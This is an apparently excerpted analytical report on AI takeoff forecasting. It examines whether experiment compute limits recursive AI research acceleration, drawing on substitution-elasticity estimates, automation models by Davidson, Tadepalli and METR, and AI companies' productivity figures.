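The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. If α is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

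Acceleration stops well before research reaches the ceiling, because each extra researcher adds less as compute becomes scarcer. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, progress accelerates at the start only if r, measured with both labour and compute as inputs, is above 2. This threshold rises to 2.6 after a tenfold increase in labour and to 5 after a thousandfold increase. The central estimates of r for AI are far below 5.

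Whitfill and Wu derive the long-run version of this result. If σ is below 1 and better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

### The argument from factories

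Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI borrowed one from US manufacturing. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI cites a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ between labour and capital in that industry is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concludes that even this much dependence on capital would make a software explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

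Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, wasn't sure how Epoch AI got from 0.7 to less than a tenfold improvement. The loss of acceleration may explain that estimate. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, progress stops accelerating once labour has grown (r − 1)^2.5-fold, which would be only 5.7-fold even if r were 3.

Other economic estimates add little support to the case for an explosion. Davidson had been told that they put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

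His main reply is that a ceiling this low is hard to believe. A ceiling of 6 would mean that trillions of the best possible AI researchers, thinking arbitrarily fast, could never make software improve more than six times as fast as it does now. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited labour, he finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Researchers with that much labour could run smaller experiments, design each one better, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. But this is a judgement about the quantity in dispute, and someone who expects experiments to be the limit could accept a low ceiling.

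The statistics behind the factory estimate are also a poor guide to such large changes, because economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by about a factor of two. Davidson calls the extrapolation "truly heroic". If the number of researchers doubles, the formula predicts that research speeds up by 38% with ρ at −0.4 and by 41% with ρ at 0. Only extremely good data could distinguish these two predictions, but adding researchers can make research at most 5.7 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, while there is no limit if ρ is 0.

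Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well with their existing methods, but later invent methods that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think quickly might invent such methods in days or weeks rather than decades, but a method that needs far fewer experiments may not exist.

Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. That exceeds the 5.7-fold ceiling. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the kind of improvement an intelligence explosion would bring.

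Davidson argues that AI research can advance in several ways and needs only one that isn't limited by compute. Developers could learn from small experiments, improve the tools around a finished model, or have models generate training data for their successors. But the gains from any one of these may run out before developers cross a wide effective FLOP gap.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least 5 orders of magnitude (about 17 doublings) in effective training compute within a year on existing chips, and he puts the chance of one at 10% to 40% despite the bottleneck. He and Eth assumed a usual pace of two doublings a year, so software would have to improve more than eight times as fast as usual for the whole year. With α at 0.5, this is possible if ρ is −0.2 but not if ρ is −0.4.

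He adds that within his preferred range the exact value of ρ makes little difference early on, while labour is no more than 3 orders of magnitude above the human contribution. In the table above, though, a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. Both are large speedups, but the threefold difference between them matters for a feedback loop that has to outpace diminishing returns.

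### Researchers with an abacus

The CES formula treats compute and labour symmetrically, which leads to an absurd result. If a company had today's AI researchers but only an abacus for a computer, its managers could use ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5 to calculate that unlimited computing power would speed up their research only 5.7-fold, even though the researchers could barely do any AI research without computers.

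The best answer is that the managers started with the wrong value of α. Setting it to 0.5 means that an extra 1% of either input is equally useful, which is obviously false for a company with an abacus. Another researcher would be worth almost nothing to that company, while another computer would be extremely valuable. With the correct weights, the formula predicts a huge gain from compute. Real AI companies pay very high salaries while their researchers complain about a lack of chips, which suggests that neither input is close to worthless at the margin.

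That answer doesn't explain the history of the field. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly 8 orders of magnitude and research labour by perhaps 3 or 4, while companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on chips. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, labour should have become the scarce input long ago, and the share spent on chips should be shrinking. It would also be a strange coincidence if the two inputs were in balance just now, after growing at such different rates.

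Defenders of a low σ can replace compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments, those that each use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Training runs have grown about as fast as the compute for experiments, or faster, so a company can run no more of these experiments than it could ten years ago. On this measure, labour hasn't fallen behind the number of experiments, and companies have to buy more chips every year to keep running the same number. Davidson accepts that this version holds up better against the historical objection than the simple one.

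This view still gives an implausible result for a company whose staff think ten times as slowly as OpenAI's. It implies that the company would gain almost nothing from more chips, because its staff couldn't keep the existing ones busy. But they could use extra chips to run every test at full scale or to search through designs automatically. Evolution, after all, produced intelligence by trial and error without any researchers. Perhaps extra compute always helps, while the benefit of extra labour levels off. A formula with that property would fit the history and still limit the feedback loop.

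### What AI companies' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu made the only attempt so far to estimate σ using data on AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. If the ratio hardly changes, companies need both in fairly fixed proportions. In equation form,

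ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee for each 1% fall in its relative price. At that value, labour could replace compute without limit, and the loop would accelerate if r were above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments as the input. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because the number of FLOP each one takes has grown faster than the price of a FLOP has fallen. Companies have still shifted their budgets towards compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The new estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing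 without extra experiments.

The same budgets support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a given amount of compute or a given fraction of a frontier training run. The standard errors, which allow for errors in the data, are 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. Even if σ were two standard errors above the frontier estimate, it would be only 0.74, which implies a ceiling of about 7 if α is 0.5.

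One test in the paper counts against the raw-compute version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if that version is right. But the frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show companies running fewer of them as each one required more compute. The ratio looks doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024, because an estimated 90% of its research and development compute went to something other than final training runs, although different accounting may explain part of the gap.

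Both versions have other problems. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and the method assumes that every researcher is equally good. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive.

That paper suggests better ways to measure σ. Companies could run the randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill proposed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. They could also ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. But the predicted speed-up from a doubling hardly varies with ρ. Asking about a hundred times the staff would distinguish the values better, if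 managers can imagine such a team, because the formula predicts a speed-up of about 4 times if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times if ρ is 0.

### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) that were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

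The experiments used small amounts of compute. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper on the transformer, reports experiments totalling about 4e19 FLOP, run on a single machine whose eight chips had about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and checking that the answer is the same doesn't require training a model. Some of these, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across chips, still need many chips for a short time.

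Barnett asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more total compute than GPT-2's training run took, and about half if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips at once. He expects the true effect of such limits to be smaller, since researchers short of compute would design experiments that need less of it.

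This is good evidence that people can come up with and first demonstrate important ideas on very little compute. It is weaker evidence about how much compute a company needs to find out which ideas to adopt. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, and most later tests at larger scale. He also counts each innovation once, whether it improved efficiency by a few percent or a hundredfold, and leaves out the leading companies' secret methods and training after pretraining.

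The transformer shows why the compute needed for validation matters. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but most of its advantage over the LSTM appears only in far larger runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a member of Sanderson and colleagues' team, concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's numbers are compatible with that if most of the compute went to validation. In that case, a million AI researchers could produce thousands of plausible ideas that each took as little compute to develop as the transformer, and the company would have to choose which few to test in a large run.

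The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 would take 1e24 FLOP, 10 to 100 times less than the leading training runs of 2025. It is unclear from Barnett's data whether researchers need larger experiments as the easy ideas run out or are just using the chips they have.

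### Software that makes experiments cheaper

The argument so far assumes that the supply of experiments depends only on chips. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles both AI labour and experiments. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1.

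The compute needed per experiment might not fall as quickly as the compute needed for AI labour, since experiments consist largely of training models, while AI labour consists of running them. Suppose the compute needed per experiment halves only once for every two doublings of software. If labour can't replace experiments, they limit the rate of progress, and r has to be above 2.

An analysis counts this effect twice, though, if it leaves the effect out when explaining the past and then adds it to a forecast. Past software progress also reduced the compute that experiments needed, so it should be included in the inputs when estimating r. With OpenAI's growth rates and a weight of two-thirds for compute, research input then grew at a continuous rate of about 1.88 a year (⅔ × (1.3 + 1.1) + ⅓ × 0.85) instead of 1.15, which reduces r from 0.96 to 0.58. Reducing the compute per experiment therefore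 removes the ceiling but not diminishing returns. With these numbers, software would still have to improve about thirtyfold a year before the loop accelerated on fixed chips, the same as with σ at 1.

More efficient software also doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need if they have to be near the frontier. When software efficiency doubles, a company normally uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute, so an experiment with 1% of that compute needs as much as before. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become rarer over the past decade without slowing software progress. This is a fair point, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the growth of training runs may have driven much of the measured progress. If it did, the steady pace doesn't show that a shortage of near-frontier experiments is harmless. A company could also stop enlarging its models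 for a while and use less and less compute for each experiment on existing ones, for as long as the results still apply to the next generation.

Some critics would drop the CES formula altogether because it is static. It describes how compute and labour combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries change tomorrow's inputs. They prefer an equation in the style of Charles (Chad) Jones's growth models:

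growth rate of A = constant × (A^γ × K)^a × (A^δ × L)^b × A^(−β)

As before, A is the level of software and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents a and b measure how much research depends on compute and labour. The new terms are γ, which measures how much software progress increases the experimental work each chip can do, and δ, which measures how much it improves AI researchers. With K and L fixed, growth accelerates if γa + δb exceeds β.

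The equation shows that it matters how much a gain in software improves researchers, as well as whether it improves them. Nobody can yet measure δ, and no other field offers a comparison. But the equation has no ceiling only because it multiplies compute and labour together, which assumes that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu's model is already dynamic and includes the CES formula, so choosing a Jones-style equation doesn't settle whether labour can replace compute.

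### Better-chosen experiments

AI researchers could also learn more from each experiment. Forecasters call this skill research taste, which covers choosing a direction, picking the experiments most likely to be informative and interpreting the results.

The AI Futures Model calculates research effort by multiplying research taste by the number of experiments a company can run. Research effort then determines how fast software improves. Automated coding raises the number of experiments, but by less and less as compute becomes the limit. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when the number of experiments is fixed.

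Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. On a fixed number of chips, with no further gain from coding,

growth rate of A = constant × A^(m − β)

If m exceeds β, progress accelerates through better taste alone, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. This happens in 38% of simulations that use the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In 17%, each doubling of research speed takes less than about 70% as long as the one before. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't sustain an explosion.

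The developers estimated m indirectly, from guesses about how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones do, and from data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range at other skills. It is an extrapolation to assume that AI taste will improve at a similar rate and keep improving beyond the best people. The 38% figure also doesn't account for the limits on how much anyone can learn from a fixed set of experiments, however well chosen.

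Where taste enters the equation matters more. The AI Futures Model multiplies all research effort by taste. If better judgement instead counts as more or better labour inside the CES formula, a negative ρ puts the same ceiling on it as on other labour. Treating taste as a multiplier seems reasonable for modest improvements, because a good researcher can get the same answer from fewer runs. It is less plausible for a thousandfold improvement if an idea's value at scale can't be predicted from smaller experiments.

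Forecasts that leave out the compute used for experiments can't show whether software can replace it. Tadepalli notes that a shortage of this compute could hold back AI progress, but leaves that and the division of chips between uses to later work. His simulations therefore describe a world in which experiments don't limit progress.

### When chips set the pace

If neither cheaper experiments nor better taste overcomes the limit, automated research brings a one-off gain in software, after which progress depends on the supply of chips. The calculation below shows how this changes the effect of the compute requirement. It assumes that labour becomes unlimited on the day AI takes over AI research, that experiments don't get cheaper, and that training and experiments each use a constant share of the world's chips. It sets λ (the gain from parallel work) and r to 1 and α to 0.5. It also assumes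 that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a recent rate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

| | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only keeps pace with chips | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Unlimited labour, ρ = −0.4 | 3.1 years | 5.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Unlimited labour, ρ = −0.2 | 2.4 years | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Unlimited labour, ρ = −0.1 | 1.1 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |

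Unlimited labour shortens takeoff in every row, and with ρ at −0.1 it closes most of the 4-OOM gap in about a year. But it shortens the time to close both gaps by nearly the same amount, so the extra 2 OOMs still add almost two years, compared with six weeks in the loop with r at 1.25 and no limit on experiments. If the stock of chips only doubled every year, they would add more than three years.

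Chips could set the pace even if AI researchers needed no experiments at all. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms pay off only in larger training runs:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries do not raise capability until the company trains with more compute. Automated researchers could then accumulate excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. Each tenfold increase in training compute would raise capability a hundredfold, so progress might be fast, but its pace would be set by how quickly companies acquire chips.

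AI progress can be fast even if chips limit it. METR's simple model leaves out the fully automated coding and superhuman research taste that produce the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios. At current rates of growth in compute and software, AI still becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035 in most of the METR model's simulations.

If experiment compute is scarce, the amount of compute needed for full automation again affects takeoff speed. A higher requirement leaves a wider gap for new chips to close. It also delays the date when the world has enough compute, so takeoff depends on how fast the world is adding chips by then. A 3.3-fold increase every year can't continue indefinitely, because power, money and permission to build are all limited. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United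 States.

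## The loop before full automation, and how strong it is now

Before AI can do all of AI research, it does some of the tasks and people do the rest. Much of the takeoff before full automation may happen in this period, when the tasks that still need people limit how much AI can speed up research.

### What the unautomated tasks do

In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). This assumes that research consists of many equally important tasks and that AI keeps pace on the ones it takes over. Researchers then concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − x. If AI takes over half the tasks, for example, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and output doubles.

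AI can do more than keep pace, because a company can run far more AI researchers than it employs people. A huge amount of AI labour on the automated tasks partly makes up for slow work on the others. How far it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, here between research tasks. With unlimited AI labour, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − x)^(1/(1 − σ))

Davidson's best guess for σ is two-thirds, which makes the exponent 3. The maximum is then the cube of the minimum:

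| Share of tasks automated (x) | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Automating the last few tasks increases the boost most. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the minimum boost from 10x to 100x, while going from zero to 20% raises it only from 1x to 1.25x.

The formula gives the boost on the day AI takes over the tasks. Faster research then uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost to progress shrinks. Davidson warns that the formula may greatly overstate progress if the effective FLOP gap is wide. The formula also leaves out experiment compute, which can hold back research even when AI does every task.

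He uses a toy model to show how partial automation affects takeoff. In the model, AI automates tasks at an even rate as effective compute crosses the gap, and progress speeds up by the minimum boost. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks then takes 40% of the time it would take without AI's help, which makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast. The full simulation gives about the same speedup.

The size of the gap doesn't affect that ratio. The table below applies it to effective compute that would otherwise grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and repeats the calculation with the maximum boost:

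| | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| Minimum boost | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Maximum boost | 1 year | 1.5 years | 6 months |

Partial automation therefore reduces the number of years that a larger compute requirement adds, but a gap that is 50% wider still takes 50% longer to cross. The toy model's times are too short because it leaves out diminishing returns and assumes that AI speeds up growth in chips and spending as much as it speeds up software.

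### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The toy model also assumes that all progress lets AI do more tasks, but some software progress only reduces the compute needed to run AI. A company can then run more AI researchers, but they can do only the same tasks as before. This brings full automation closer only if the researchers discover something that widens AI's abilities or use the saved compute to think for longer.

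Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency from capability in a model where the research staff and the stock of chips are fixed. Each 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

In this model, getting better at an already automated task counts as an efficiency gain, even if AI becomes better at it than any person. Capability increases only when AI can do a new task.

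The next table uses his formula and his central value for σ, 0.61. It shows total research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. The columns give the amount of AI labour in the same units.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 1 | AI labour 10 | AI labour 100 | AI labour 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 207 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 958 |

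Raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 adds little if AI can do only half the tasks, and raising AI's share of tasks from 50% to 99% adds nothing if there is only as much AI labour as human labour.

Software progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ reflects the losses from parallel work and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. The efficiency returns, r, are measured by the cost of running AI. The capability returns measure how quickly software progress raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research. In the long run, the lower of these two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

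In this model, the share of research that only humans can do shrinks but never reaches zero. The loop can still produce acceleration without full automation if that share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of better hardware. He combines this with three estimates based on training and gets an overall rate of 2.5-fold a year. He then divides the logarithm of that rate by the logarithm of the growth in AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year, to get the returns.

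Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He also estimates how working time is divided between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

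These estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent acceleration. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of his simulations. In 37% of them, capability improves fast enough for acceleration but efficiency doesn't, while the reverse happens in 7%.

The capability estimate has weak support, though. It depends on the distribution of tasks longer than four hours, and METR's set has only 15 such tasks with measured human times, none longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks as short as one hour, each doubling of the task length AI can handle lets it take over only about 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research.

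The efficiency estimate could easily be too high as well, because it counts only staff as a research input. If experiment compute also counts, research input has grown about 3.2-fold a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli includes that growth rate as the upper end of his range.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced its main ideas to a model with 8, in about 15 hours of work. Its central equation is

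growth rate of A = C^a × (L / (1 − f))^b × A^(−β)

Here, A is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. The term L/(1 − f) is the minimum boost from Davidson's formula, so extra AI labour on automated tasks never makes up for a shortage of people on the remaining tasks. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

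Kwa chose ranges for the inputs from other forecasts and from asking colleagues:

- AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026, which made human researchers 1.3 to 2 times as productive.
- Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at that point.
- Effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise AI's share of research from 50% to 73%.
- The exponent β is between 0.3 and 1.
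- Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in mid or late 2032 (the note gives both dates). This date depends much more on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute AI needs to take over more of the work than on the other inputs. Even with β at 0.9, the median is 2034. Delaying it past 2036 would take both steeply diminishing returns and slow automation.

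In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, even though people still do some of the work. Kwa calls the result "clearly transformative AI".

Automation supplies only part of that increase. Kwa's ranges put the labour exponent b between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of research, which multiplies labour by 100, speeds up software progress only 1.6- to 5-fold. Much of the rest comes from the growing supply of chips. In the simulations Kwa plots, software grows very fast but less than exponentially, so the model describes a rapid takeoff without a software intelligence explosion.

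Kwa meant most of his assumptions to be cautious. An exception is the assumption that labour can always make up for some missing compute, but he expects this to matter little because the ratio of labour to compute changes by at most a factor of 100 in the period. The inputs are educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

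### A wide gap can weaken the loop

Once AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates doesn't depend on the compute requirement. Before then it can, because a wide gap means each software improvement automates fewer tasks.

Tadepalli doesn't discuss this, but it is easy to calculate from his condition. Suppose the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises from 20% to 99% over a gap of a given size, and the share only humans can do shrinks at a constant proportional rate across that gap. Suppose also that running efficiency improves in step with training efficiency, efficiency returns are 1.07, and σ is 0.61.

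| Gap between 20% and 99% of research tasks | Fall in human-only share per tenfold software gain | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 9-fold | 2.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 6 OOMs | 2.1-fold | 0.87 |

In the first two rows, the loop accelerates slightly, with efficiency as the limit. In the last row it doesn't accelerate at all, because the remaining human tasks shrink too slowly. A higher compute requirement could therefore put full automation further away and also remove the acceleration that would have helped to reach it.

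The result depends on σ. If σ is 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the capability returns are about 2 even with a 6-OOM gap. Once AI does all the research, human tasks no longer limit it.

Estimates of the gap's width also differ. Tadepalli's figures for task length imply that about 2 OOMs of effective compute take AI from 20% to 99% of research tasks, while Kwa's ranges imply between 4 and 11. In the upper part of Kwa's range, capability would be a tighter limit than efficiency, contrary to Tadepalli's main result. The two estimates rest on different guesses about how ability turns into finished work, and neither is based on direct measurement.

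All of this concerns the gap within AI research. If full automation requires a lot of compute only because of tasks outside AI research, the loop is as strong as before but may do little for those tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones can accelerate by themselves, because only they feed back into AI research. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics, while a lack of data slows its progress on others. According to the paper, this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though a narrow system might discover a learning method that helps everywhere.

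### A calculation of the loop's current strength

The same paper has the most direct attempt to calculate how strong the loop is now. Its condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of software progress > 1

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity, it compares models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their training compute. Scores rise by 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The paper assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

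The loop then sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires the gain of about 15% per point mentioned earlier. The paper compares this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to the paper's figure of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

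Technical workers in a METR survey reported a smaller gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point. Gains in staff productivity also overstate gains in research, because experiments need chips as well as people.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress of up to tenfold a year, counting improvements made after the main training run. If research inputs still triple each year, that pace would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% would exceed. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs are growing fivefold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

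The paper also describes a way to use company budgets to estimate the gain in research effort. The estimate depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and on how far a better model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. Given the paper's range for how far it can, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the least favourable value, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Companies haven't published how much of their research spending goes to running AI, though OpenAI's announcement suggests that the share is rising quickly from a low level.

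On this evidence, the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, though it is not far from doing so if the highest estimates are right.

The calculation holds the supply of chips and data fixed. In practice, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. The paper shows that these economic loops add to the software loop, so the two together could produce acceleration even when neither could alone. It leaves the economic loops out of the calculation because they work more slowly.

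### What AI companies measure

Most other evidence comes from the companies themselves, and few of their figures measure the speed of research directly:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using Claude | about 4 times | Anthropic's survey of its staff |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic's count of its own code |
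| Research decisions where Claude did better than people | 64% for a model tested in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its researchers |
| Share of AI research work that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, against less than 1% in February | Anthropic's ratings of its own work |
| Share of research compute spent on running AI for coding | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's account of its own use |

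The share of work that Claude leads is the closest measure of x in Davidson's formula. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 types of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks.

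If AI had fully automated 26% of the work, the formula would give a boost of 1.35 to 2.5 times. The 26% figure may overstate automation, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. It may also understate AI's help, because Claude can speed up tasks that people lead. The fourfold boost in the staff survey would require AI to have automated 37% to 75% of the work, so the survey fits the 26% figure poorly unless Claude greatly speeds up the tasks that people lead.

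The eightfold rise in merged code is an even worse guide to research speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. Kwa's model applies the same rule to all of AI research.

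Tests of AI on research problems also give mixed results. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program or training method more efficient, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems. This unevenness could produce short spurts of progress. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to almost nothing, training becomes at most twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the step that AI can't yet improve.

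## Whether late arrival means slower or faster takeoff

The loop is probably too weak to sustain itself today, so its eventual strength depends on conditions at the time AI takes over AI research. A high compute requirement probably delays that point. A world that reaches it in the 2040s would have more chips than one that reaches it in the 2020s, but would also have used up more of the easy discoveries.

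Forecasts usually pair early arrival with fast takeoff. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives odds on the length of takeoff before full automation. If his median requirement were about 1e31 FLOP, he would put about 40% on less than a year, 70% on less than three years and 90% on less than ten. With the median of 1e36 in his report for Open Philanthropy, the figures are a little over 20%, 50% and 80%. But a high requirement also allows a wider gap, so these odds don't show whether the loop itself runs faster or slower when it starts late.

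### Two worlds when AI takes over AI research

Suppose AI can do all AI research at 1e31 effective FLOP in one world and at 1e36 in another. The second world needs 5 more orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose software supplies 2 of them, and chips and spending supply the other 3. If companies in both worlds divide their compute in the same way, the starting conditions compare as follows:

| When AI takes over AI research | 1e36 world compared with 1e31 world |
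|---|---|
| Level of software | 100 times as high |
| Physical compute for training | 1,000 times as much |
| Physical compute for experiments | 1,000 times as much |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | the same |
| AI researchers, if running costs rise with the square root of the requirement | about 300 times as many |
| AI researchers, if running costs don't rise | 100,000 times as many |

The square root reflects developers' usual practice of dividing extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data.

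For takeoff before full automation, comparing a higher compute requirement for full automation with a lower one matters only if the higher requirement also makes AI research harder to automate. Otherwise, AI research is automated on the same date and with the same chips in both cases. Takeoff after full automation begins when the requirement is met, so a higher requirement always changes its starting conditions.

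### The pile of chips

Davidson's figure of about ten trillion AI copies if the training requirement is 1e36 FLOP assumes that each copy needs 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. If the training run lasts about four months, it uses 1e29 effective FLOP per second, which is enough to run ten trillion copies. By comparison, he counts only tens of thousands of people working on the software of leading AI systems.

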